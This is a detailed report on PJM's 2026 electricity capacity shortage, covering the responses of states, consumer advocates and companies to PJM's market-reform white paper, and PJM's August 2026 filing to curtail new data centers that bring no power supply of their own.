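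On the day the paper came out, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that they expected PJM to move faster than its own timetable, with reforms before the auction scheduled for May 2027. They expected lower capacity prices for existing plants and longer-term payments for new ones. Paying old and new plants differently would cost customers less than raising the price for all plants, but it would depart from the single auction price that PJM has used since 2007.

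Even with fast reforms, a new plant would take at least four years, so one contracted in 2027 could start producing electricity in 2031 at the earliest. PJM's pilot of Path B is due to end in 2030.

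## May to September 2026: how states, consumer advocates and companies answered the paper

PJM hoped the region would agree on enough of the white paper during 2026 to start changing its markets. It held three workshops over the summer. At the first, on June 12, Tribulski, the PJM executive who ran them, asked participants whether they accepted PJM's diagnosis, what they thought of each path's trade-offs, and whether the paper had missed a better path. PJM also wanted to know which paths participants would take first, so it could limit the formal work on new rules to those.

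The July 15 program (Connolly 2026, *Agenda*) included panels on long-term contracts and flexible demand. Speakers included representatives of Ohio's utility commission, the power producer Vistra and Emerald AI, which makes software that adjusts data centers' power use. For July 29, Connolly listed speakers from Dominion and East Kentucky Power Cooperative, among others. Reporters could attend but could not quote anyone without permission, so the public record is mostly slides and papers.

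PJM then cancelled two August workshops and asked for written papers instead. Its *Request for Papers* (2026) listed seven questions, including which path PJM should pursue, what states should do alongside it, and which parts of the market PJM should leave unchanged. By mid-September PJM had posted 33 papers, which its *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshops* (2026) lists by author. Google had the Brattle Group write one on long-term hedges. Neither the Data Center Coalition nor American Electric Power, an Ohio-based utility that has threatened to leave PJM, submitted one. A utility that left would not be subject to whichever path the region chose, but it would have to arrange its own reserves.

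### What caused the shortage

The economist Ron McNamara had no criticisms of PJM's paper. In *Reliability and Electricity Market Design* (McNamara 2026), he told the July 15 workshop that the problem had existed for a long time and had only recently become urgent. Other speakers wanted to change the paper's diagnosis, usually in ways that would shift costs to others.

Constellation argued that data centers had made the shortage worse but had not caused it. It cited a February 2023 report in which PJM warned that old plants might retire faster than developers could replace them. Data centers then grew faster than the report expected, and politicians became more sensitive to prices, but in Constellation's view the underlying problem stayed the same.

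Pennsylvania's consumer advocate took the opposite view. Felder and El Atieh, who presented for the office, said the root cause of the shortage was the attempt to connect data centers faster than anyone can build the infrastructure to serve them. They compared this to driving a 12-foot truck under an 11-foot bridge. They rejected wholesale prices, a lack of long-term contracts and politicians' reluctance to accept high prices as causes. They also said PJM had not shown that higher prices or longer contracts would bring enough new supply.

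Felder and El Atieh also questioned whether price alone should balance supply and demand. When orders exceed capacity, many industries with large fixed costs make customers wait as well as charging them more. Gas and electric utilities have traditionally put customers in a queue or given them interruptible service until the infrastructure is ready. In a gas shortage, households keep their supply while customers who can burn another fuel lose theirs. Felder and El Atieh want households to have similar priority over data centers with backup generators.

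The consumer advocate and Constellation disagree less than they suggest. Retirements and slow construction used up PJM's spare capacity before data centers arrived. But data centers accounted for nearly all the growth in demand before the December 2025 auction, so the consumer advocate better explains why the shortage came when it did. Constellation's explanation matters more for how long it will last.

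The Ohio Manufacturers' Association doubted that there was a crisis. In *The Grid Performed, PJM's Crisis Narrative Did Not* (2026), it calculated that PJM had about 9,700 MW of reserves available within 30 minutes during the hottest hours of July 2, three times the roughly 3,200 MW PJM needed. It asked FERC and Congress to investigate whether PJM's forecasts, market rules and connection delays were producing fair prices.

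That margin depended partly on demand response, which PJM estimated at 5,000 to 6,000 MW during the same day's peak. Without it, reserves might have been only 500 to 1,500 MW above the requirement. July 2026 also came before the first year for which PJM fell short, so a good day then is weak evidence about the shortage PJM is worried about. Still, the association had reason to question forecasts that customers are already paying for.

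### New Jersey's investigation

In August 2025 New Jersey's legislature ordered the state's utility regulator to find out whether the capacity market provides reliability at the lowest cost. A year later, Lahvis and colleagues reported that it no longer does. They largely accepted PJM's diagnosis and agreed that a price set for one year is not enough to attract new plants. But they called data centers the main cause of the current risk and focused their recommendations on them.

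Capacity's share of the total cost of wholesale power rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025. The report supports the temporary price cap and cites an estimate from Pennsylvania's governor that the cap will save the region $45 billion over four delivery years, including about $5 billion for New Jersey. The estimate may be high, because it puts the savings for the first two years at $18 billion, while the market monitor's estimate for one of those years and PJM's rerun of the auction for the other total about $13 billion.

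New Jersey prefers an approach closest to Path B, with a limited amount of Path A. The report says data centers should bring new capacity or accept curtailment before other customers, and PJM should stop buying capacity for those that bring none. A state law passed in 2026 puts much of this into effect. The law also lets a data center offset its demand by paying other customers to reduce theirs, which may be quicker and cheaper than building a plant.

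A state acting alone would get only part of the benefit. New Jersey could require its own data centers to bring supply, but its households would still pay auction prices that data centers in Virginia or Ohio had pushed up. Its data centers would also lose power before those in neighboring states, which might lead developers to build elsewhere. The report therefore calls a regional curtailment rule the strongest tool available, even though New Jersey cannot adopt one by itself.

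The report is more cautious about long-term contracts. New Jersey could require its electricity suppliers to sign some, but because it lost in court in 2014, it would have to let them negotiate their own terms. It could not set the capacity price or require the contracted plants to sell in PJM's auction. Customers could therefore pay for capacity twice. If a supplier contracted for 500 MW from a plant that then failed to sell in the auction, the supplier's customers would pay for the plant and also for 500 MW of replacement capacity. With FERC's approval, PJM could reduce this risk by letting a state take part of its demand out of the auction and serve it separately.

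Lahvis and colleagues also want separate prices for summer and winter, and an auction closer to the delivery year. A later auction would use better forecasts, but owners of old plants would have less notice when deciding whether to keep them open. The later date would also disrupt New Jersey's default electricity service, which buys power through staggered three-year contracts timed to match PJM's current auction schedule.

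### Long-term contracts for whom?

Constellation's position was close to Path A. Like PJM, it blamed the lack of long-term contracts for leaving customers exposed to the auction price. It would protect them with hedges and let that price move without caps.

The arrangement would benefit Constellation, which owns many existing plants and could earn more if PJM lifted the cap. Constellation argues that old plants need investment too. It told the workshop that renewing a nuclear unit's license costs at least $250 million and converting a coal plant to gas costs $250 million to $500 million. At the current cap of $325 per megawatt-day, a reactor selling 1,000 MW of capacity would earn about $119 million a year from the capacity market, enough to cover a $250 million relicensing in just over two years. At the 2024/2025 price of $28.92, that would take almost 24 years. A reactor earns most of its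 income from energy, so low capacity prices alone might not close it, but an owner would hesitate to invest after watching the price change so much.

Industrial customers in Ohio also wanted a version of Path A, but one that would pay new plants more without raising the price for existing ones. Kurtz (2026) presented the proposal for the Ohio Energy Group in *Bifurcated Capacity Market Under PJM Path A Option 2*. PJM would offer new plants a long-term price high enough to finance them, while existing plants would keep receiving short-term prices with a cap and floor.

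The table shows why large customers like the idea. It assumes PJM buys 150,000 MW, of which 5,000 MW comes from new plants that need $600 per megawatt-day. The quantities and the $600 price are invented.

| Arrangement | Paid to new plants, per MW-day | Paid to existing plants, per MW-day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, at the cap (new plants not built) | None | $325 | $17.2 billion for 145,000 MW |
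| One price, high enough for new plants | $600 | $600 | $32.9 billion |
| Separate prices | $600 | $325 | $18.3 billion |

With separate prices for new and existing plants, securing the new plants would cost $1.1 billion a year, compared with $15.7 billion under a single price. Almost all of the saving would be income lost by owners of existing plants, including Constellation. Lahvis and colleagues warn that this loss could lead some of those plants to close early. In a shortage, losing an old 500 MW plant does as much harm as failing to build a new one with the same rating, so PJM would have to set the price for existing plants high enough to keep them open.

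Power producers also wanted PJM to limit its emergency purchase of new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. In June, Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise's *Joint Stakeholder Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026) supported a single purchase based on the shortfall in the latest auction, while the region considered the white paper's longer-term reforms. A larger purchase would bring more new plants into later auctions and could lower the price existing plants receive.

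Data center companies can already get long-term supply without Path A. Felder and El Atieh point out that these companies already sign contracts directly with power producers, and no price cap applies to those contracts. In the backstop debate, the Data Center Coalition and local utilities proposed that suppliers bid for the amount of capacity they wanted on behalf of new large loads. It was the only proposal to win the necessary two-thirds of members' votes, but PJM's board chose another design. The plan would have let companies decide how much new supply to pay for, but PJM would have had no guarantee that they would order enough.

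Felder and El Atieh thought Path A could lock households into today's high capacity prices for years. They also noted that PJM had suggested contracts much shorter than new plants need by its own account in the paper. Customers could then give up the chance of lower prices without getting the plants.

### Reliability by state, or by choice

Pennsylvania state senator Gene Yaw, who chairs the Senate committee on energy, was an early supporter of Path B, but he wanted reliability to vary by area rather than by type of customer. In a May 20 letter to PJM, *Comments on PJM White Paper* (Yaw, 2026), he asked for different reliability standards and higher capacity charges in zones where state policies had contributed to a shortage.

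Senator Yaw blamed Virginia and Maryland for attracting data centers while their climate policies forced power plants to close. He thought Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia should benefit from having kept their plants. He objected to the region-wide price cap that Governor Josh Shapiro had secured because it removed surcharges that would have made customers around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory pay more. He would keep a cap in areas with enough supply and add surcharges elsewhere.

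In the letter, Yaw also complained about the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market that Virginia had recently rejoined. He wrote that allowances had risen to the mid-to-high $50s per ton and that a plant that buys them can set the price of electricity for everyone. At $55 per ton, allowances would add $22 per megawatt-hour to the costs of an efficient gas plant that emits about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. Pennsylvanians would pay that increase whenever such a plant set their price, but energy prices differ by location when transmission lines are full, so they would not always pay it.

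PJM already assigns emergency cuts to zones that lack capacity, so part of Yaw's plan would extend an existing practice. His argument that a state should bear the consequences of its own choices is reasonable, but assigning them by zone is crude. Households near a cluster of data centers would get less reliable power along with the data centers, which Connect and Manage was supposed to prevent. Pennsylvania could also lose its advantage if data centers there outgrew local supply, because its own customers would then face the surcharges and cuts.

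The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, proposed letting large loads choose among three kinds of service. A data center with firm service would bring or pay for capacity that could reach it, and take responsibility for transmission. With non-firm service, it could connect sooner but would lose power first, and PJM would not plan capacity or transmission for it. Transition service would be temporary and require a deposit, with deadlines for obtaining firm supply.

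This plan addresses one of Path B's fairness problems by letting data centers choose less reliable service instead of having PJM assign it. Maryland's households would also avoid paying for capacity and power lines that a data center might never use. Developers would pay for certainty with new supply or a deposit. But the choice would mean less if firm service were unavailable for years because new plants took so long to build.

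### The consumer advocate's Paths D and E

Felder and El Atieh thought PJM had made Path B sound more radical than it needed to be. They argued that a grid can offer both firm and non-firm service without abandoning its common reliability standard. They also proposed two more paths, which they described as preliminary.

Under Path D, a data center would wait to connect until the power plants and transmission lines it needed were ready. Under Path E, it could connect earlier but would face mandatory curtailment before PJM used paid demand response, unless it brought new capacity in a suitable location. Both paths would keep households from losing power before data centers did, charge large loads for the transmission upgrades they required, and keep those loads out of the capacity auction until they had supply.

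Path D protects existing customers more fully. A data center that hasn't connected can't cause a shortage or raise energy prices, whereas one on Path E uses power for most of the year. The burden of Path D would fall on developers waiting for turbines and on states that lose jobs and tax revenue to other regions. Path E would burden developers less but would need a reliable way to cut power to their data centers.

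The consumer advocate cited FERC in support of making data centers pay. On June 18, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It described the orders as "speeding the integration of large energy users" while keeping power reliable and affordable. Path E fits both aims fairly well, but Path D fits reliability and affordability better than speed because it could leave a data center waiting for years.

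The market monitor wanted a similar result through contracts. In Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed connect and manage design V1* (2026), released in June, the monitor preferred that data centers bring new generation suited to where and when they use power. For data centers that did not, PJM would hold an auction to buy enough to cover their demand and the associated reserves. According to a later summary from the monitor's office, IMM (2026), the auction would cover all expected data center load that lacked a 15-year contract with new generation.

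That could require far more capacity than the power producers wanted PJM to buy. Data centers would pay for it, and other customers' bills would no longer rise because of demand that had not yet arrived. Owners of existing plants would earn less from the high prices that a shortage brings. The monitor's plan also depends on new plants being available to buy, and holding an auction or offering a 15-year contract cannot get a turbine delivered by next year.

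Felder and El Atieh also objected that PJM had paid too little attention to market power in all three of its paths. Graf had acknowledged the risk in Path A, but the advocate wanted stronger monitoring whichever path PJM chose.

### GridLab's case for ending the capacity market

GridLab, an energy research group, wanted to go further than Path C. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design Workshop*, O'Connell (2026) proposed ending the capacity market and relying on very high energy prices during shortages, backed by long-term contracts. In the title of another paper, GridLab and the energy think tank RMI argued that Path C "will work for PJM".

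O'Connell's most useful argument is that capacity payments slow the connection queue. To sell capacity in PJM, a new plant needs a type of connection that requires detailed studies of whether its power can reach customers under particular conditions. Many developers apply for one to get capacity payments, including some who will never build. PJM then uses the studies to assign expensive grid upgrades to the whole group. Some projects drop out, so PJM has to study the rest again, and the delay raises capacity prices and attracts more applications.

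PJM offers a simpler connection for plants that sell only energy, but few developers use it because they would give up capacity payments without connecting any sooner. Texas has no capacity market and requires only upgrades at the point where a plant joins the grid. O'Connell credits this approach with letting Texas add plants faster than any other region. Texas met record demand of 91 GW with little effect on prices, and an official assessment put its summer reserve margin at about 68%. GridLab also cites modeling in which crowded transmission lines would not force PJM to hold back plants' output during a shortage.

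The Texas record is stronger evidence for faster connection than for ending the capacity market. Texas has both faster connection and no capacity market, so it is unclear how much of its growth came from high shortage prices and how much from simpler studies. PJM might speed up connections while keeping capacity payments. It has also changed its queue since many of the delays O'Connell describes. The first round under the new process drew 811 projects with about 220 GW of capacity, though the number that get built will be a better test of the process than the number that applied.

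O'Connell also argued that the capacity market had rewarded gas plants for performing badly. After many of them failed in winter storms, PJM lowered their ratings, which left less capacity to sell and helped push up the price. Owners then earned more from plants that PJM considered less reliable. He said the lower ratings had made 20% of PJM's capacity "vanish". That overstates the effect on the shortage, because PJM uses the same ratings to calculate how much capacity it needs, so the requirement falls when they do. But an owner can still earn more from a plant with a lower rating if the price rises enough.

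Developers of solar plants and batteries would gain most from faster connections, since they don't have to wait for gas turbines. Existing plants would lose their capacity payments. Customers without contracts would pay more during shortages. Felder and El Atieh noted that regulators could still change the formulas behind those prices with the "stroke of the pen".

The Sierra Club declined to choose a path, and its *Principles to Guide PJM Market Reforms* sets out seven tests for any reform. The group wants those who supply load forecasts to have a financial stake in their accuracy, and it does not expect higher prices or longer contracts to work unless PJM also fixes connections and transmission. It says existing customers should not have to guarantee the income of new plants or give up reliability for new loads. It also wants PJM to respect states' choices of energy sources and let every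 capable resource compete, which would help the clean energy projects it supports.

These principles would rule out a version of Path A that required households to sign expensive contracts for data centers' benefit, but would probably allow one in which data centers signed the contracts themselves. They give less guidance on how quickly a data center should be able to connect, the question on which consumer advocates and developers disagree most.

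### FERC's complaint about PJM's process

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, doubted that PJM could turn these conflicting answers into rules in time. At PJM's annual meeting on May 12, she described its stakeholder process as "slow where it must be fast, opaque where it must be transparent". Perkins Coie reports that she also considered the process vulnerable to vetoes and saw signs of a legitimacy crisis. According to Yaw, Swett suggested that PJM, with 13 states and the District of Columbia, may have "grown too big to function".

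The 2025 debate over large loads supports part of that criticism, since it took five months and the members never agreed. But the board then wrote its own plan, so the members could slow PJM down more than they could stop it. PJM had still not chosen a path on the white paper by mid-September.

On the day of Swett's speech, FERC announced that its chairman and commissioners would lead a conference on July 23 on changing how PJM makes decisions. In its notice, FERC asked for "actionable reforms" that would help PJM respond to the grid's needs more quickly. Perkins Coie saw the conference partly as a way to gather the evidence FERC would need if it later ordered changes.

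FERC has limited power over PJM's internal affairs. In 2004 a federal appeals court stopped it from dictating how California's grid operator chose its board. FERC had argued that the choice of board was a "practice" affecting electricity rates, and section 206 of the Federal Power Act lets it regulate such practices. The court limited that power to practices that directly affect rates or are closely related to them.

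Under that ruling, FERC could probably require deadlines, clearer grounds for decisions or different voting procedures in the processes PJM has on file, if it showed that those processes significantly affected rates or service. It would have more trouble choosing PJM's board members or deciding who may join its committees. Perkins Coie also warns that PJM could lose the support it needs from states and investors if it moves too fast. Investors would find a ten-year contract less attractive if half the region were trying to overturn the rules behind it.

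FERC has clearer authority over the market itself. If it found PJM's capacity rules unjust or unreasonable, it could order new rules that include parts of Path A or Path C. Path B would still need the states' cooperation.

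## The curtailment plan PJM filed in August 2026

While the region debated the white paper, PJM turned Connect and Manage into rules it could file with FERC. A task force of its members met five times between March and May to discuss the plan. On May 19 the board moved the work into the accelerated process it was already using for the Reliability Backstop Procurement, because any capacity PJM bought through the backstop would leave less load to curtail.

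### From Connect and Manage to IRAS

On June 30, members voted on 11 curtailment proposals, including versions from local utilities, consumer advocates, NRDC and the demand response company Voltus. None won two-thirds support. Members came closer to agreeing on a registry of large loads, which seven of the ten member-written proposals included, according to PJM (2026). In a July poll, 82% of the 66 respondents considered registration necessary for charging data centers the cost of new capacity.

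On the day of the vote, Virginia's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition wrote to PJM suggesting a different order of curtailment. They planned to draft model state rules by February 2027 that would let utilities curtail designated large customers or make them run their backup generators. Utilities would take these steps only after PJM had used every other measure, including demand response, and just before it ordered wider blackouts. This was a concession by the coalition, which had fought PJM's 2025 proposal. But paid demand response would usually have ended the shortage before utilities turned to the data centers, so the data centers would have had little reason to bring new supply.

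The capacity auction for 2028/2029 also opened that day. On July 14 PJM announced that it had bought 138,318 MW at the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day, or about $16.4 billion for the year. The price was 2.5% lower than in December, but PJM bought about 3,800 MW more, so the total cost hardly changed. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), utilities outside the auction added another 10,864 MW, but the region was still 6,831 MW short of its requirement.

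Since December the requirement had risen by about 3,600 MW and supply by about 3,400 MW. Installed capacity had grown by only 1,294 MW, so higher ratings probably explain much of the increase in supply. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

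On July 27, the board announced that it had rejected the voluntary backstop PJM's members had endorsed and ordered a mandatory curtailment plan, though no such plan had won two-thirds support. In the letter explaining the decision, PJM cited two failed auctions, about 70,000 MW of new large loads expected by 2038, and the retirement of about 15,000 MW of power plants since 2022.

The board changed its January version so that PJM would stop buying capacity for most future large loads that brought no supply, and data centers could be paid when they were curtailed. It also renamed the plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS), because the rules for connecting large loads were the subject of a separate FERC case. The new name presents curtailment as a service that data centers provide to the grid, which helps PJM's legal argument because FERC can set a price for a wholesale service.

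### The obligation and the pledge behind it

PJM filed the plan on August 13 in docket ER26-3515. Its basic rule would require the load-serving entity for a new large load to secure new capacity at least equal to the load's peak demand. If the entity did not, PJM would put the uncovered part of the load among the first to be curtailed in a shortage, but would not fine the entity or refuse to connect its customer.

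PJM cites the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in support of this rule. The White House introduced the pledge in March 2026 and expanded it in July. Companies that sign it promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay its full cost. By August the signatories included many utilities, 23 governors and 38 data center companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

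PJM cites the pledge in support of nearly every part of the plan. PJM uses it to justify expecting data centers to bring supply, leaving those that don't out of the auctions, and suggesting that some might turn down payment for being curtailed. PJM also wants states to use the registry to check whether companies keep their promise. The pledge is good evidence that large companies consider the obligation tolerable, but it is weaker support for imposing it on everyone, because the plan would also bind companies that never signed.

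### Which customers count as new large loads

A large load is a site with a combined peak demand of 50 MW or more, roughly what 25,000 to 50,000 homes use. PJM would add together one company's facilities within a mile of each other, so a company could not avoid the rules by building three 40 MW data centers side by side. Facilities with different owners would count separately.

In June, FERC had suggested a narrower definition that covered only new commercial and industrial customers connected at more than 69 kilovolts and excluded data centers that share a site with a power plant. PJM dropped those limits. It wanted existing sites in the registry too, and it saw no reason for a data center's connection voltage to affect whether it could be curtailed.

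Only new large loads, meaning those that enter service after June 1, 2027, could be curtailed under IRAS. If a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW after that date, the added 30 MW would count as new. The rule is less clear for a 200 MW data center that adds 100 MW. PJM's July 27 design, *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy*, would count the addition. But the definition PJM filed covers additions at sites that were previously below 50 MW. Read literally, it would exempt the larger site's expansion unless the extra 100 MW qualified as a large load on its own. Such an exemption would give companies a good reason to expand old sites instead of opening new ones.

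The cutoff date also means IRAS would start small. On a hot day in July 2027, PJM could curtail only the data centers that had connected in the previous few weeks, even though it expects to be thousands of megawatts short that summer. The plan would become more useful as new sites opened.

PJM proposed no end date for the plan, but it could stop applying for a time. If PJM secured enough capacity for three delivery years in a row, PJM would treat every new large load as an ordinary one. If a shortage returned in 2036/2037, for example, only loads that opened after June 1, 2036 would count as new. A data center could therefore become exempt without ever bringing supply, if it waited long enough and others built the plants.

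IRAS would not apply in areas where a utility covers its own requirement outside the auction. PJM would instead bar such a utility from buying more existing plants to serve new large loads, because those purchases would only move the shortage to its neighbors.

### The registry

PJM needs to know where large loads are to work out how much load to curtail. The plan would therefore require load-serving entities to register every large load, existing or new. Each entry would give the site's location, peak demand, expected growth, opening date and any new supply matched with it. Entries would also list backup generators, their fuel and any permit limits, which would help a utility judge whether a site could keep running through a curtailment.

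Suppliers would have to register existing sites by March 1, 2027, and new ones before they opened. PJM would check the entries with local utilities and could also consult the data centers. False information could bring federal penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC could see individual entries under confidentiality rules, while the public would see only totals by area.

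Even without IRAS, the registry would make errors in PJM's load forecasts easier to catch, because it would list opening dates and contracts. A company could still register a project and then cancel it, though.

### Earning an exemption with new supply

A data center that brings its own new capacity (BYONC) could avoid being curtailed first. The capacity could come from a new power plant or battery, an increase in an existing plant's output, a retired plant that returns to service, or a plant that switches to a more efficient fuel. New demand response would also count, so a data center could pay other customers to use less power. Under the July design, PJM would not give credit for keeping an old plant open past its planned retirement.

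PJM would measure the new supply in unforced capacity (UCAP) and convert it to the amount of load it covers. At the 2027/2028 factor of 0.926, covering 200 MW of load takes 185.2 MW of UCAP. A company could supply that with about 240 MW of new gas turbines or 265 MW of eight-hour batteries. The 185.2 MW includes a share of the region's reserve, so a fully covered data center would leave other customers' reserves roughly unchanged.

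The data center and its supply could each be anywhere in PJM, so a site in Virginia could rely on a plant in Illinois. The rationale is that PJM plans its transmission system to deliver power throughout the region. The broad choice of locations makes supply easier to find, but the Illinois plant would be little help to Virginia when the lines between them are full. PJM would let states add stricter location rules.

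Besides being under contract, the new supply would have to clear a PJM capacity auction for the year in question. To ensure that it did, the owner would have to offer it at a price of zero for ten consecutive years and could not sell it outside PJM. The owner would still receive the auction price, along with whatever the data center paid. The supply would stay matched with the same data center until the site closed. Demand response could cover a data center for a few years until a new power plant took over for the rest of the ten-year commitment.

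If the plant were late, its owner would owe PJM a penalty, and the data center could be curtailed until the plant opened. If the plant were in service but broke down during a shortage, the data center would keep its exemption. PJM treats other customers the same way, and they don't lose power just because a particular plant fails.

A data center could be exempted if it was matched with a new plant that first sold capacity in the December 2025 or July 2026 auction. PJM had already counted those plants when it calculated the shortfall, so these exemptions would leave the shortfall unchanged while reducing the load PJM could curtail. PJM accepted this because the plants' owners had not known about the rule when they made their offers.

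PJM asked FERC to approve the plan by October 12. The first auction under the new rules was scheduled for December 9, and companies had to report their arrangements 50 days earlier, by October 20. If FERC approved the plan on October 12, they would have only eight days to report a contract under approved rules. Companies that missed the deadline had another chance before a later, smaller auction for the same year.

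A data center could also get credit for capacity that PJM bought through the backstop. PJM would divide both the credit and the cost among areas according to their forecast load growth. The local electric distributor would then decide which new large loads received the credit. If the distributor didn't tell PJM its decision by April 1, PJM would divide the credit among those loads in proportion to their size.

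### How much load each area could lose

Before each delivery year, PJM would compare the capacity it had secured with the full reliability requirement and divide any shortfall by the average rating of its resources. At the 2027/2028 average of 77.2%, a shortfall of 6,500 MW of UCAP would let PJM call on up to 8,400 MW of load. PJM could never call on more than the new large loads that lacked supply, and it could not call on any in a year without a shortfall.

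PJM would then divide the total among areas in proportion to their uncovered new load. Suppose a region has two zones, and a 300 MW data center in Zone A has bought 185.2 MW of new UCAP, which covers 200 MW of its load and leaves 100 MW uncovered. Other new sites in Zone A have 500 MW of uncovered load, and new sites in Zone B have 1,400 MW. The region is 772 MW of UCAP short, which PJM converts to 1,000 MW of load. On one hot evening, PJM needs to curtail only 400 MW of that load.

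| | Zone A | Zone B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large load without supply | 600 MW | 1,400 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Most that PJM could call on that year | 300 MW | 700 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Amount called on that evening | 120 MW | 280 MW | 400 MW |

If Zone A's distributor spreads its 120 MW cut evenly over the uncovered load, the data center has to cut 20 MW. Without its own supply, it would have to cut about 55 MW in the same event. It could remove the remaining risk by buying another 92.6 MW of UCAP or receiving that much credit from the backstop.

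The cuts might not be split evenly. PJM would tell each distributor how many megawatts to cut, and the distributor and the state would choose the customers. If a state started with sites that have backup generators, the data center could lose all 100 MW of its uncovered load while a neighbor lost nothing. It is less clear whether a state could spare new data centers altogether and cut an old factory instead. Under the proposed tariff, distributors would make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads", meaning those without enough supply. But PJM also told FERC that states could apply their own definition of a large load when choosing customers. If they could, a data center would need both a power plant and a state rule to be sure it was exempt.

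### A curtailment, step by step

PJM could issue an alert the day before an expected shortage, warning utilities that it might call on IRAS. In an affidavit attached to the filing, Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, described what its dispatchers would do on the day itself.

They would start by running all available generation, from cheapest to most expensive, and calling on customers who had offered to use less at a given price. If reserves were still too thin, they would stop exports without guaranteed delivery to neighboring grids. By then, PJM would have declared the first of three national levels of energy emergency. Next, it would cut customers who had chosen a non-firm transmission service, which PJM was developing for large loads willing to limit their use of the grid.

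PJM would call on IRAS only after that, by telling each affected distributor how much to cut. In the two-zone example, it would order Zone A's distributor to cut 120 MW. Under the July design, the distributor would have ten minutes to complete the cut, whereas customers who are paid to reduce demand get at least 30. A data center with enough backup generation could switch to it and keep working. If reserves were still too low, PJM would move on to pre-emergency load management and the later emergency steps.

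PJM could also order curtailment in a single area. If the region had enough power but the lines into Zone B were overloaded, curtailing the data center in Zone A might not help. PJM would then send its order only to Zone B, for up to 700 MW. Dispatchers could change the sequence of steps in a fast-moving emergency, as they can now.

In a summary for the public, PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presents IRAS as protecting households from power outages in extreme weather, though PJM would trigger it earlier, when reserves or major transmission lines were at risk. PJM argued that if it called on demand response first, new data centers could avoid curtailment by relying on resources that other customers had paid for.

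PJM was confident that utilities would comply. An IRAS order would be an operating instruction under national reliability standards, and distributors must follow such instructions unless doing so is unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. The exception for physical impossibility could apply where a data center shares a breaker with its neighbors, a problem utilities had raised in 2025.

### Paying data centers to switch off

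A data center that reduced its load on PJM's orders could receive up to half the rate PJM charges power plants that fail to perform in an emergency. In June, FERC had approved the same half rate for customers who fail to deliver pre-emergency load management. PJM argued that a megawatt is worth less at this early stage than when the grid is close to blackouts.

If the full rate were $3,000 per megawatt-hour, an invented figure, the half rate would be $1,500. The data center that cut 20 MW in the example would then receive $120,000 for a four-hour event. Running diesel generators would cost it about $23,000 in fuel, at the price PJM used in 2025. The payment would more than cover that fuel, but it might not cover the cost of stopping work at a site without generators.

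PJM's July design had the other customers in the area compensate the data center, because they benefit when it is cut first. In the filing, PJM let states decide who would pay and whether a particular data center should receive anything. The distributor would run the program, and PJM would help with billing if asked. A data center could accept a lower rate or no payment, and PJM suggested that signatories of the pledge might do so. A data center would also get nothing if the state set up no program and the data center didn't ask for one.

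This arrangement respects the states' authority over retail rates, but it makes payment uncertain. Two identical data centers on either side of a state line could respond to the same order, and one could receive $120,000 while the other received nothing. A state that did pay would also have to explain to households why they were compensating a data center for a shortage it helped cause.

### Leaving uncovered loads out of the auction

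From the 2029/2030 delivery year, PJM would stop buying capacity for most new large loads that had no supply of their own. To calculate how much capacity to exclude, it would start with all new large loads in its forecast. It would subtract those already in the 2028/2029 forecast, which would stay in the auction whether or not they had supply, and later additions covered by BYONC or the backstop. It would then convert the remainder to UCAP and subtract it from the requirement it uses to draw the demand curve.

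Suppose the full requirement is 160,000 MW. The forecast includes 12,000 MW of new large loads, of which 6,000 MW were in the 2028/2029 forecast and another 2,000 MW have new supply. At a factor of 0.926, the remaining 4,000 MW equals 3,704 MW of UCAP. PJM would subtract this from the full requirement and draw its curve around 156,296 MW. The table applies the current curve's percentages, before any temporary price cap.

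| Price on the demand curve | Capacity PJM buys without the exclusion | With the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Up to 158,400 MW | Up to 154,733 MW |
| Half the maximum | 162,400 MW | 158,640 MW |
| Zero | 169,600 MW | 165,674 MW |

At most prices, PJM would buy roughly 3,700 to 3,900 MW less. Customers' savings would depend on supply. If sellers offered only 150,000 MW, PJM would buy all of it at the maximum price with or without the exclusion. If they offered 158,000 MW at low prices, PJM would again buy all of it, but the exclusion would lower the price from the maximum to about 58% of it. In a shortage as deep as the one in July 2026, an exclusion of this size would therefore save households nothing at first. Once supply began to catch up with demand, it would still prevent later data centers from keeping the price at its maximum.

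In January the board had kept large loads in the auction partly so that more customers would share the bill. The July version seems to do the same, because it changes how much capacity PJM buys but not who pays for it. The board's letter describes the exclusion as an adjustment "for load forecasting purposes only". PJM would also add curtailed load back when calculating each customer's peak demand for capacity charges, so curtailment would not lower those charges. Uncovered data centers would apparently keep paying for capacity even though PJM bought none for them.

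PJM would add a data center's demand to the demand curve in the same auction as its new supply. If the two amounts are equal and the supply is offered at a price of zero, the price for everyone else should stay about the same.

The exclusion could also keep IRAS in force for a long time. PJM would reduce the requirement only when drawing the demand curve and would still use the full requirement to decide whether there was a shortfall. In the example, an auction that bought exactly 156,296 MW would have met the reduced target but left the region 3,704 MW short of the full requirement. IRAS would go dormant only after three years without a shortfall, which would be hard to achieve until most new data centers had supply.

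### PJM's legal case

PJM filed the plan under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, so it had to show that its rules were just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. It also had to show that they stayed within federal authority.

PJM based its argument about authority on how responsibility is divided in an ordinary emergency. FERC found in 2004 that PJM decides where, when and how much load to cut, while the local utility decides how. IRAS would keep that arrangement and require nothing of the states. PJM also cited the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, which let FERC regulate payments for demand response because they are part of the wholesale market, even though the customers who use less are retail customers. The comparison is close for payment but looser for curtailment, since customers in those programs had volunteered.

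PJM pointed to the planned model rules from Virginia's regulator and the Data Center Coalition as a sign that states would do their part. Those rules support PJM's view that states should choose which customers to curtail, but they would curtail data centers after demand response instead of before it, as PJM plans.

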